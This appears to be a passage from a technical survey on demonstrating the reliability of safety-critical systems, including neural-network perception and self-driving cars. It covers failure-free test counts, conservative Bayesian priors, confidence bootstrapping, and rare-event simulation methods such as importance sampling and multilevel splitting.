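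Testers must choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose they plan 299 tests, see one failure, and carry on to 473 because that total allows one failure. A network with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing all of the first 299 tests, and a 2.6% chance of failing one of them and then passing the remaining 174. The testers would therefore accept it 7.6% of the time, and could no longer claim 95% confidence.

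### What 95% confidence means

Before the tests, the bound on the failure rate is random because it depends on which inputs the testers happen to draw. Once the tests are done, the bound is a fixed number, and the true failure rate either lies below it or does not. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, gives this as the reason statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability. Passing 299 tests therefore does not make it 95% likely that the failure rate is below 1%.

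Suppose a company tests 1,000 networks, of which 990 fail on 1.1% of inputs and 10 fail on 0.01%. Each of the 990 has about a 3.7% chance of passing 299 tests, so about 36 of them will pass, along with nearly all of the other 10. Most of the networks that pass will have a failure rate above 1%, even though the test worked as designed.

Specialists also describe confidence as if it were probability. Ladkin and Littlewood, for example, describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. To calculate that chance, engineers need a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the tests (the next section covers priors).

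### Where test counts become impractical

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running at once.

Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure if they tested a single unit, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 units at once.

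Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly, unlike a flight-control program, which takes 10 or more inputs a second. If a system took one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure would fall from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They doubt that this helps much with real-time systems, partly because testers must also check whether each answer is right. Image recognition presents a similar difficulty. A computer can run a network on recorded images far faster than a car's camera would supply them, but somebody still has to label the images.

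Another possible way to reduce the testing needed is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that confirming independence at the required level would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

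Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a Bayesian argument. As Littlewood summarises it, a system that has run for some period without failing has only a 50:50 chance of surviving the same period again. By the same reasoning, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the next million.

Kalra and Paddock applied the binomial formula to cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The distances are much shorter for more common events, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

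These are the smallest possible distances, since they assume no fatal crashes. If the cars did have fatal crashes, estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 fatalities and 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance of success. The human fatality rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet could be tested for decades against an outdated figure.

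Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive such distances before releasing their cars. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. By September 2026 its successor, Waymo, had reached 271 million miles without a driver, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. This is close to the RAND figure, but the two are not directly comparable because RAND used a fatality rate for all American roads and vehicles, whereas Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, a limitation noted by analysts cited in Quartz (2026). Injuries are common enough to compare statistically over this distance. Waymo publishes its crash rates with 95% confidence intervals, and reports separate rates for a city only if its cars have driven enough miles there.

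Nuclear protection systems have more modest targets, and testers can simulate the emergencies they respond to. For the Sizewell B requirement of one failure in a thousand demands, 99% confidence takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. The original target of one in ten thousand would take about 46,000. According to Littlewood, engineers ran the larger test after regulators had licensed the station, but Littlewood and Strigini say the testing supported only the one-in-a-thousand figure. Experts re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that figure sufficient.

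The impossible test durations apply to what engineers can show by counting failures before a system enters service. Littlewood stresses that a system may still be that reliable, and that years of operation may eventually show it. Butler and Finelli expected major disasters to become more frequent unless engineers changed how they designed and verified life-critical systems. Civil aviation's record since then suggests that careful development can make systems more reliable than tests can demonstrate, at least for conventional software. The calculations also don't rule out combining test results with other evidence, or using simulations in which rare failures occur more often.

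### "Plugging in the numbers"

The formulas are so easy to use that engineers can forget the conditions behind them. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers want to put their hours of operation into a table and read off a safety level. They describe a client who hopes to use an operating system for a critical function and has logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. The target is fewer than one failure in ten million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million failure-free hours, so the logs look more than sufficient.

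Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the calculation requires future inputs to have the same distribution as those in the logs: "Not merely similar; but identical." For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their critical job. The supplier's logs omit this mode because it has nothing to do with normal operation, and the client may not know it exists. If that combination occurs in the new application, the program will fail despite its perfect record.

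They also argue that the exact sequences of inputs in the logs would have to recur, which seems stricter than necessary. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a random sample of a thousand. The problem is that the logs are not a random sample from the new application.

No number of tests can make up for kinds of input that the tests omit. An engineer who wants to claim a failure rate below 0.1% needs separate grounds for believing that such inputs occur much less than 0.1% of the time.

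### Independent trials

Trials must be independent, meaning that one trial's result does not affect or help to predict another's. Ladkin and Littlewood note that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared when it starts, to help generate random numbers. Successive runs therefore start from different states, and an engineer cannot assume that they are independent.

A more common problem in machine learning is that test data come in groups, such as the frames of a video or several scans of one patient. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian a tenth of a second later, so 10,000 frames contain much less information than 10,000 separate encounters.

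To find out how much less, score each frame as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of any two frames in the same clip. In a clip of m frames, the variance of the number of failures is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the frames were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing the number of frames by it gives the equivalent number of independent frames. For 10,000 frames in 200 clips of 50, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the frames are equivalent to about 637 independent ones. If no frame shows a failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about 0.47%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent frames.

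Recording more frames per clip hardly helps. Going from 50 to 100 frames in each of the 200 clips doubles the total to 20,000, but raises the equivalent number of independent frames only from 637 to 651. Doubling the number of clips instead would raise the equivalent number to 1,274.

If the detector never fails, every score is zero and the correlation ρ cannot be estimated from the data. The design effect also describes variance, so combining it with the rule of three gives only an approximate bound. It is safer to treat each clip as one trial and count it as a failure if any frame in it fails. If 200 independent clips contain no failures, the upper bound on the share of clips with a failure is about 1.5%. When the clips are equally long, the same bound applies to the share of frames that fail, because that share cannot exceed the share of clips with a failure.

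### An unchanged system

The binomial model assumes that the failure probability stays the same throughout the tests, but it may change if developers repair the system partway through. They might assume that each repair improves the system, so that results from earlier versions are still relevant. *Reliability growth models* formalise this assumption by fitting a trend to the failures of successive versions and extrapolating it.

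Littlewood cautions that testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In the testing of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures and 1,054 seconds after 130. The estimate rose less than fourfold, but this took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Littlewood also cites large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

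A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier results give no bound on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as new and counting only the tests since the last repair. This advice seems even more apt for learned models, since retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the original failure.

Restarting the test count after every software change is very demanding. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the developers updated the software monthly and restarted the count each time, the fleet could never accumulate the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show that it matches human drivers on reported injuries.

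### A correct oracle

Wrong labels make some correct outputs count as failures, which limits how low a failure rate the tests can support. Suppose a network makes no errors, but the human labels are wrong for 0.5% of images. In 10,000 tests, the network will appear to fail about 50 times, and the upper bound on its failure rate will be about 0.63%. More tests would bring the bound closer to 0.5% but not below it.

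Engineers can deal with these false alarms by having experts re-examine the 50 images. Failures that the oracle misses are harder to find, because they are hidden among 9,950 apparent successes. If a labeller and the network both overlook a pedestrian in fog, the label and the output agree and the test counts as a success. To show with 95% confidence that such failures make up less than 0.1% of inputs, experts would have to recheck 2,995 randomly chosen test images without finding one, and their own checking would have to be reliable at that level.

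If the oracle misses a known share of failures, engineers can adjust the bound to account for it. If it misses half of them at random, 299 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound of about 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

Incomplete records also affect comparisons with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimate that includes unreported crashes puts the rate at 382. A self-driving car whose sensors recorded every minor collision could therefore appear to crash twice as often as a human driver when their true crash rates were equal.

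### Repeated tests and many classes

Repeated testing raises the chance that a bad network will pass. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of a network, all with failure rates just above 1%, and test each on a fresh set of 299 inputs. The chance that at least one version passes is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If they report only that version, the claim of 95% confidence is badly misleading.

Reusing the same 299 inputs for every test can be worse, because developers who see which images the network got wrong can train it on those images until it passes, even if it has hardly improved on any others. The test set has then become training data, and the binomial calculation no longer applies.

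A partial remedy is to keep the test set secret, tell the developers only whether each version passed, and divide the 5% allowance among the planned attempts. For 20 attempts, a network with a 1% failure rate must have at most a 0.25% chance of passing each test. This requires 597 failure-free tests instead of 299, so a secret test set twice as large can be used for 20 attempts. If the developers learn which inputs failed, they need a new set.

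The same division applies to claims about many classes at once. To keep the chance of any false pass below 5% across the 1,728 traffic-sign classes discussed earlier, engineers would need 1,040 failure-free tests per class, or about 1.8 million in total.

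## Can other evidence reduce the testing needed?

Engineers know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked, how it performed in simulation and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the test results. An assessor first expresses the knowledge as a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that failure rate would have produced the observed results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities form the *posterior*.

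A simple case is the company from the previous section, where only 1% of the 1,000 networks are good. A good network passes all 299 tests with probability 0.97, and any other network does so with probability 0.037. The posterior probability that a network which passed is good is therefore (0.01 × 0.97) ÷ (0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.037), or about 21%. If half of the company's networks had been good, that probability would have been 96%.

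### The beta-binomial model

A real failure rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so assessors often use a smooth prior called the beta distribution. Its density at rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1), where a and b act roughly like counts of failures and successes in imaginary earlier trials. If the system then fails k of n real trials, the posterior is another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The average failure rate under the posterior is

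(a + k) ÷ (a + b + n).

Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. The estimates in CUBICS come from this prior.

The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many failures, but when there are none, priors that may all look neutral can give estimates that differ tenfold. After 100 failures in 10,000 trials, the uniform prior gives an average of 1.010%, and the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another common default, gives 1.005%. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives 0.10%, the Jeffreys prior gives 0.05%, and a prior with a = b = 0.1 gives 0.01%.

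The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, since it gives only a 0.1% chance that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 2,994 failure-free trials, one fewer than the classical test requires.

Safety assessors usually see few failures or none, so their conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that assessors who choose a prior for mathematical convenience add assumptions they cannot justify.

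### The least favourable prior

Littlewood, Peter Bishop and others introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* in 2011 to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0001". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the tests.

Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues identifies this prior. Let ε be the rate that the developers aimed for, θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it, and t the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. The assessor also names a rate so low that no real system could beat it. The theorem states that the least favourable prior has just two possible rates, one at or below ε with probability θ, and one above t with probability 1 − θ. The proof has three steps:

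1. Divide the possible rates into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to t, and above t. For any prior, a single well-chosen rate in each range can replace all the others without changing the posterior confidence.
2. Probability in the middle range supports the claim, but the assessor never vouched for it. Moving it above t always lowers the confidence.
3. Move the two remaining rates to where they do most damage. The lower one goes where it makes the observed results least likely, and the upper one where it makes them most likely.

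If no trial fails, the lower rate ends up at ε and the upper one just above t. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence after n trials:

c = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − t)^n].

Solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials needed:

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − t)].

Suppose an assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001, and has some prior confidence that it is at most 0.0001.

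| Prior confidence in 0.0001 | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

The classical test needs 2,995 trials, so the conservative method saves testing only if the prior confidence is above about 56%.

A single failure greatly increases the number of trials needed. Once a failure has occurred, the least favourable assumption is that a good system would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the system is bad. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence and takes one in a million as the lowest possible failure rate, one failure raises the requirement from 830 trials to about 7,660. The classical test would then need about 4,740.

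### Two meanings of 95% confidence

The figures of 830 and 2,995 trials support different statements. The 2,995 trials give classical confidence, which describes only the test procedure. The 830 trials give Bayesian confidence, the probability that the failure rate is below 0.001 given the assessor's beliefs before testing and the test results.

A system with a failure rate of 0.001 has a 44% chance of passing 830 trials. This is a weak test by the classical standard, which allows only a 5% chance. It raises the assessor's confidence from 90% before testing to only 95% afterwards.

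### Miles for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues applied their theorem to the RAND example, in which self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they match the human fatality rate. If an assessor were already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles would be enough. If the assessor were only 10% confident beforehand, the cars would need 476 million.

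The conservative method requires far more driving when there are fatalities. RAND's analysis requires about 5 billion miles to show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues assumed 43 fatalities, about the number expected over that distance, and found that the conservative method would require 79 billion miles even with 90% prior confidence. They also point out that no amount of driving can support a claim stronger than the developers' original goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

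### Caution depends on the claim

Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior depends on the claim being assessed, so using one pessimistic prior for every claim can produce optimistic answers.

In the example above, suppose the assessor has 90% prior confidence and sees 100 trials without a failure. The prior least favourable to the claim that the failure rate is below 0.001 puts the remaining 10% just above 0.001, which gives an average failure rate of about 0.00018. Putting that 10% at a rate of about 0.01 is equally consistent with the stated belief, but gives an average of 0.00049. If the second prior is right, someone who used the first to predict the number of failures would underestimate it by more than half.

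Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for another claim, that a system will handle its next m demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate. Under the least favourable prior with those probabilities, the assessor needs between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges are divided. Using the whole uniform prior would therefore mean skipping some 35,000 tests or more because of the curve's shape, for which nobody had given evidence. If an assessor states probabilities for only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance to zero, however many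 successes follow.

### Evidence from an earlier version or another city

Zhao and colleagues offer a way for engineers to keep using old test results after a software update or a move to a new city, without assuming that nothing has changed. The assessor states a probability, φ, that the new failure rate is no higher than the old one.

Suppose a company's cars have driven 69 million miles in city A without a fatality, which is enough to support the claim there. The company now wants to make the same claim for city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the cars need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, they need about 19 million more miles, and if 80% confident, about 170 million.

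The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that sufficed in A because the assessor had a direct reason to believe that the cars met the developers' goal in A, while the only support in B is the comparison with A. More driving in A can even weaken the case for B. The least favourable possibility is that the cars are nearly perfect in A and just miss the target in B, and a very long clean record in A makes that more likely.

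*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) also rejects the choice between reusing all earlier evidence and reusing none. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. Assuming 90% confidence that summer is no worse, the paper estimates that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. That seems few, given that conditions became easier and the car itself did not change.

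A high φ is harder to justify for a retrained network, since retraining can introduce errors on inputs that the old version handled correctly. Zhao and colleagues consider trends, such as a fall in how often safety drivers take control, useful for planning but not for safety claims. Drivers who come to trust a car may intervene less even when they should, and an update that breaks the trend may go unnoticed until the next failure.

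### Doubts about independence

All these calculations assume independent trials. If no trial fails, the assessor cannot estimate from the data how strongly failures cluster, and must also state a belief about that. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024) uses a model in which a failure can make another failure more likely on the next trial. At the extreme, every later trial has the same result as the first, so a long run of successes provides no more evidence than a single success.

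They found that a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. After 100,000 failure-free tests in one scenario, the 99% bound was 0.000047 if the assessor was sure of independence. With a 0.35% prior probability that failures cluster, the bound was 0.1, more than 2,000 times higher.

Further successes can eventually reduce confidence. Suppose the earlier example, with 90% prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.0001, also includes a 1% probability that failures cluster. Under the same model, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is below 0.001 reaches about 98% after 5,000 clean trials but falls to 38% after 50,000. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials would rarely complete 50,000 trials without failing unless its failures clustered, so perfect clustering becomes the better explanation.

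This counterintuitive result arises because the assessor gave no specific probability to much lower failure rates, which would also explain the clean run, so the method assumes the least favourable case. Salako and Zhao show that the decline does not occur if the assessor's prior confidence is in the system having no faults at all. Such confidence may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a learned model. A few isolated failures can also help, because they rule out perfect clustering.

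### Records that omit the type of failure

Many operating records show that a system failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative).

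If there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, and ask how many more correct decisions it needs before the assessor is again 95% confident in the original claim. If the record shows the type of failure, and the assessor can set a minimum rate for each type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more. If the record omits the type, the conservative calculation gives a figure about 1,000 times lower. If the type is known but the assessor can set a minimum only for the total failure rate, no number of correct decisions is enough.

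The difference arises because an assessor who knows that the failure was a false positive can consider the possibility that nearly all of a good monitor's errors are false negatives, in which case the failure would be strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor with the less detailed record can't take this possibility into account, so even a worst-case calculation can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result.

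These numbers of decisions are far too large for a practical test, and the paper does not link them to accident rates. Its advice that developers should record the type of each failure still applies to smaller targets. This takes effort, because when a monitor intervenes, someone must work out what would have happened otherwise.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Developers can make a claim about a limited period of operation instead of trying to prove a very low failure rate before release. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators certifying an airliner need enough confidence to cover only the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

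Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast such a fleet can grow. An assessor states a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it has such faults, the method assumes the least favourable failure rate. A very high rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low one would probably not cause an accident soon, so the worst case lies in between.

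If the prior probability is 92%, a period of safe operation supports 95% confidence that the system will operate safely for five times as long. A prior probability of 82% supports the same confidence for an equal period. Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument, which assumed no such prior confidence, gave only a 50:50 chance of safe operation for an equal period.

"Five times as long" refers to total vehicle use. A fixed fleet that has run safely for two months can run for another ten months. If the fleet grows at a constant rate from zero, its total use grows with the square of time, so reaching six times the present total takes √6 (about 2.45) times as long. After one safe year, the 95% confidence therefore covers only about the next 1.45 years.

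In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month. Its period of 95% confidence immediately drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to simple vehicles in controlled places such as mines. For cars on public roads, a substantial chance of having no faults is not credible, so they recommend the method only for a short early phase. The method also assumes that neither the vehicle nor its use changes, and a single accident removes all the confidence gained from it.

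### Where could the prior come from?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. For self-driving cars, they would base much of the prior confidence on a separate safety monitor that does not use machine learning, such as one that brakes for obstacles. Engineers can verify a simple monitor by conventional methods. But its effectiveness depends on which dangerous situations the learned system creates, and these may change when that system is retrained.

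Other evidence is harder to use for the learned component itself. Salako and Muhammad propose formal interviews with experts, who would consider test results, robustness analyses (covered in a later section) and experience with comparable systems. They also cite evaluations in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. Those evaluations support a minimum failure rate, but reducing testing requires evidence that the rate is low. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes separate priors for a system's data sets, hardware and models, to be updated during operation. Somebody would still need to show how well those features predict failures. Assessors must also avoid counting the same test results twice, once in the prior and again as new evidence.

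Sceptics can argue that the method turns an expert's opinion into a number and then lets that number replace testing. If the assessor in the earlier example should have been 50% confident instead of 90%, the 830 clean trials would justify only 68% confidence, not 95%. Experts have also been badly wrong about carefully checked systems. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

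They calculate how much such mistakes matter. Suppose regulators are 99% sure that a new system's accident probability is at most one in a billion per use. Suppose also that, if they are wrong, the probability is at most one in a thousand. The average risk could then be as high as 0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3, or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. Proving an even lower accident probability with the same 99% confidence would hardly reduce the average risk.

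Bishop and colleagues still allow assessors to use priors, and they want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims proved wrong, and by how much. Such a study of learned components would give an assessor some basis for choosing between 50% and 90%.

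## How can rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

Testers can run a simulated car day and night without endangering anyone, but simulation alone does not make rare failures cheap to measure. Suppose the car crashes on one trip in a million. In n random trips, testers will see about np crashes, and the count typically varies by about its own square root. The relative error is therefore about

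1 ÷ √(np).

If a vehicle crashes on one in a million simulated trips, measuring that rate with a 10% error takes about 100 crashes, and therefore about 100 million trips. At one second per trip, a single computer would need more than three years to run them. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that measuring a probability of 10^-r with a 10% error takes 10^(r+2) runs.

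Nearly all of those trips would be uneventful. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting use more of the runs to test dangerous situations, then correct the estimate to account for this.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the car crashes only when the vehicle in front brakes hard. This happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car then crashes 1% of the time, which gives one crash in a million trips. Testers who know about this danger can make the vehicle in front brake hard in half of their runs. They will see far more crashes, but each one must count for less. The procedure has four steps:

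1. Choose a sampling distribution S(x) that gives dangerous inputs a higher probability than the operational profile Q(x) does.
2. Draw n inputs from S, run the system on each, and record F(x), which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
3. Multiply each result by a weight, Q(x) ÷ S(x), which is the input's true probability divided by the probability with which the testers drew it.
4. Average the weighted results:

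p ≈ (1/n) Σ F(x_i) · Q(x_i) ÷ S(x_i).

The estimate is right on average because S cancels out. Each input x is drawn with probability S(x) and contributes F(x) · Q(x) ÷ S(x), so the expected contribution is Σ F(x) · Q(x), which is the definition of the failure probability.

In the example, each run with hard braking has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. If the testers do 20,000 runs, about 10,000 will include hard braking and about 100 will end in a crash. The estimated probability of a crash is then 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000, or one in a million per run. The error is about 10%, because the estimate is based on about 100 crashes. If hard braking occurred only at its normal rate, the testers would need about 100 million runs to get the same precision.

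In theory, testers could do better still by sampling only the inputs that cause failures, in proportion to their true probabilities. Every run would then fail and every weight would equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. But they would have to know all the failures already, so in practice they approximate this way of sampling.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a crash from a series of increasingly close near misses. Testers first need a score for how close each run came to failing, such as the smallest gap between the car and any other vehicle. They then set a series of shrinking gaps, so that a tenth of all runs reach the first, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on. Each of these fractions is easy to estimate, and multiplying them gives the probability of reaching the last gap. If the sixth gap is zero, meaning a crash, its probability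 is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes the procedure for simulated traffic. At each level, testers discard the runs that did not come close enough to a violation and replace them with copies of the surviving runs. They simulate each copy again from partway through, so that it ends differently. Testers need not choose the levels in advance. In the versions that *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes, they discard a fixed fraction of runs each time, and the scores of the remaining runs determine the next level.

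With n independent runs at a level, the squared relative error in estimating a probability of 0.1 is 0.9 ÷ (0.1n), or 9/n. Over six levels, the squared errors add up to about 54/n. An overall relative error of 10% means a squared error of 0.01, which requires 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 in total. In the version in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015), the survivors also count towards the next level's runs, which reduces the total to 29,700.

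These totals are best cases, because copies of the same run tend to be similar and so carry less information than independent runs. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) tests a closely related method on an event with a known probability of 1.27 × 10^-10, using about 30,000 samples each time. In one run with 3,000 samples per level, the first six levels contained no failures, and the next four contained 3, 6, 59 and 582. Over 100 runs the average estimate was 1.18 × 10^-10, but individual estimates typically varied by 74%, compared with about 17% if the samples had been independent. Even so, plain simulation would need about 14 billion samples to match the 74%.

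Splitting doesn't require weights, but it needs a score that shows early on when a run is heading towards failure. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) applies splitting to aircraft that come too close together, where the distance between them is a natural score. Splitting would probably work less well for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, because the run may look normal until the last second.

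### Finding a good sampling distribution

Testers seldom know in advance which inputs are dangerous, but they can search for them in rounds with the *cross-entropy method*. They start with an adjustable distribution, such as a bell curve over the speed and distance of a vehicle that cuts in. They draw a batch of inputs, keep the most dangerous tenth, refit the curve to those, and draw again. They weight the refit so that common dangers count for more than rare ones. After several rounds, failures are frequent, and they use the final curve for importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) was an early application to driving.

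A single bell curve fits badly if the car has two unrelated weaknesses, and may cover one but miss the other. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, even though the method can use a mixture of curves. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with splitting for such cases.

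Neural networks can represent more complicated distributions. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) used one to reach a 10% error with 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling, and reports a more than 600-fold reduction for a traffic-sign classifier. When each simulation is slow, testers can also train a fast *surrogate model* on earlier results to predict where failures lie, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026).

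Searching for failures differs from estimating how often they occur. A search succeeds once it finds a single crash, which gives developers something to fix. But that crash might require a coincidence that almost never happens on the road. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did both in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. For the search, they trained a neural network to control the eight vehicles nearest to a simulated car and rewarded it for every crash. In one resulting crash, three vehicles boxed the car in. To estimate a crash rate, they had to train a second network with a different goal and keep track of the importance weights.

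### A driving test a thousand times faster

For the second task, Feng and colleagues built simulated traffic from records of human driving in Michigan. Most vehicles behaved as they do in those records. At dangerous moments, the network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would do something hazardous, such as cutting in. The researchers rewarded the network for reducing the variation in the weighted results, because with less variation, fewer runs are needed to reach the same precision.

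Ordinary training fails at this because crashes are so rare that the network gets almost no useful feedback. The researchers therefore used a technique they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes every moment at which nothing the other vehicles did could affect the chance of a crash. In the basic experiment, on 400 metres of two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

They then counted how many runs each method needed for a 90% confidence interval extending 30% either side of the estimate.

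| Test | Plain runs | Accelerated runs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The researchers checked the result of the basic experiment by simulating about 234 million plain runs. The car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs and 0.000016% of the plain ones. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate, crash types and impact speeds to within the precision of the test.

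Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the accelerated runs, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold, probably because the crashes had unequal weights. About 30 equally weighted crashes would give the required precision. The accelerated test needed about 290, from 91,000 runs, because crashes with small weights add little information.

The two test-track results are less representative. The researchers had a real car react to simulated vehicles on an empty track, but they simplified the traffic model to keep the number of laps manageable. They also calculated how many plain runs would be needed instead of doing them. A speed-up of about a thousand times seems a fairer summary, though it excludes the computing needed to train the network on 500 processor cores. Testers can reuse the trained network for several cars, since it worked about as well on a second simulated car without retraining.

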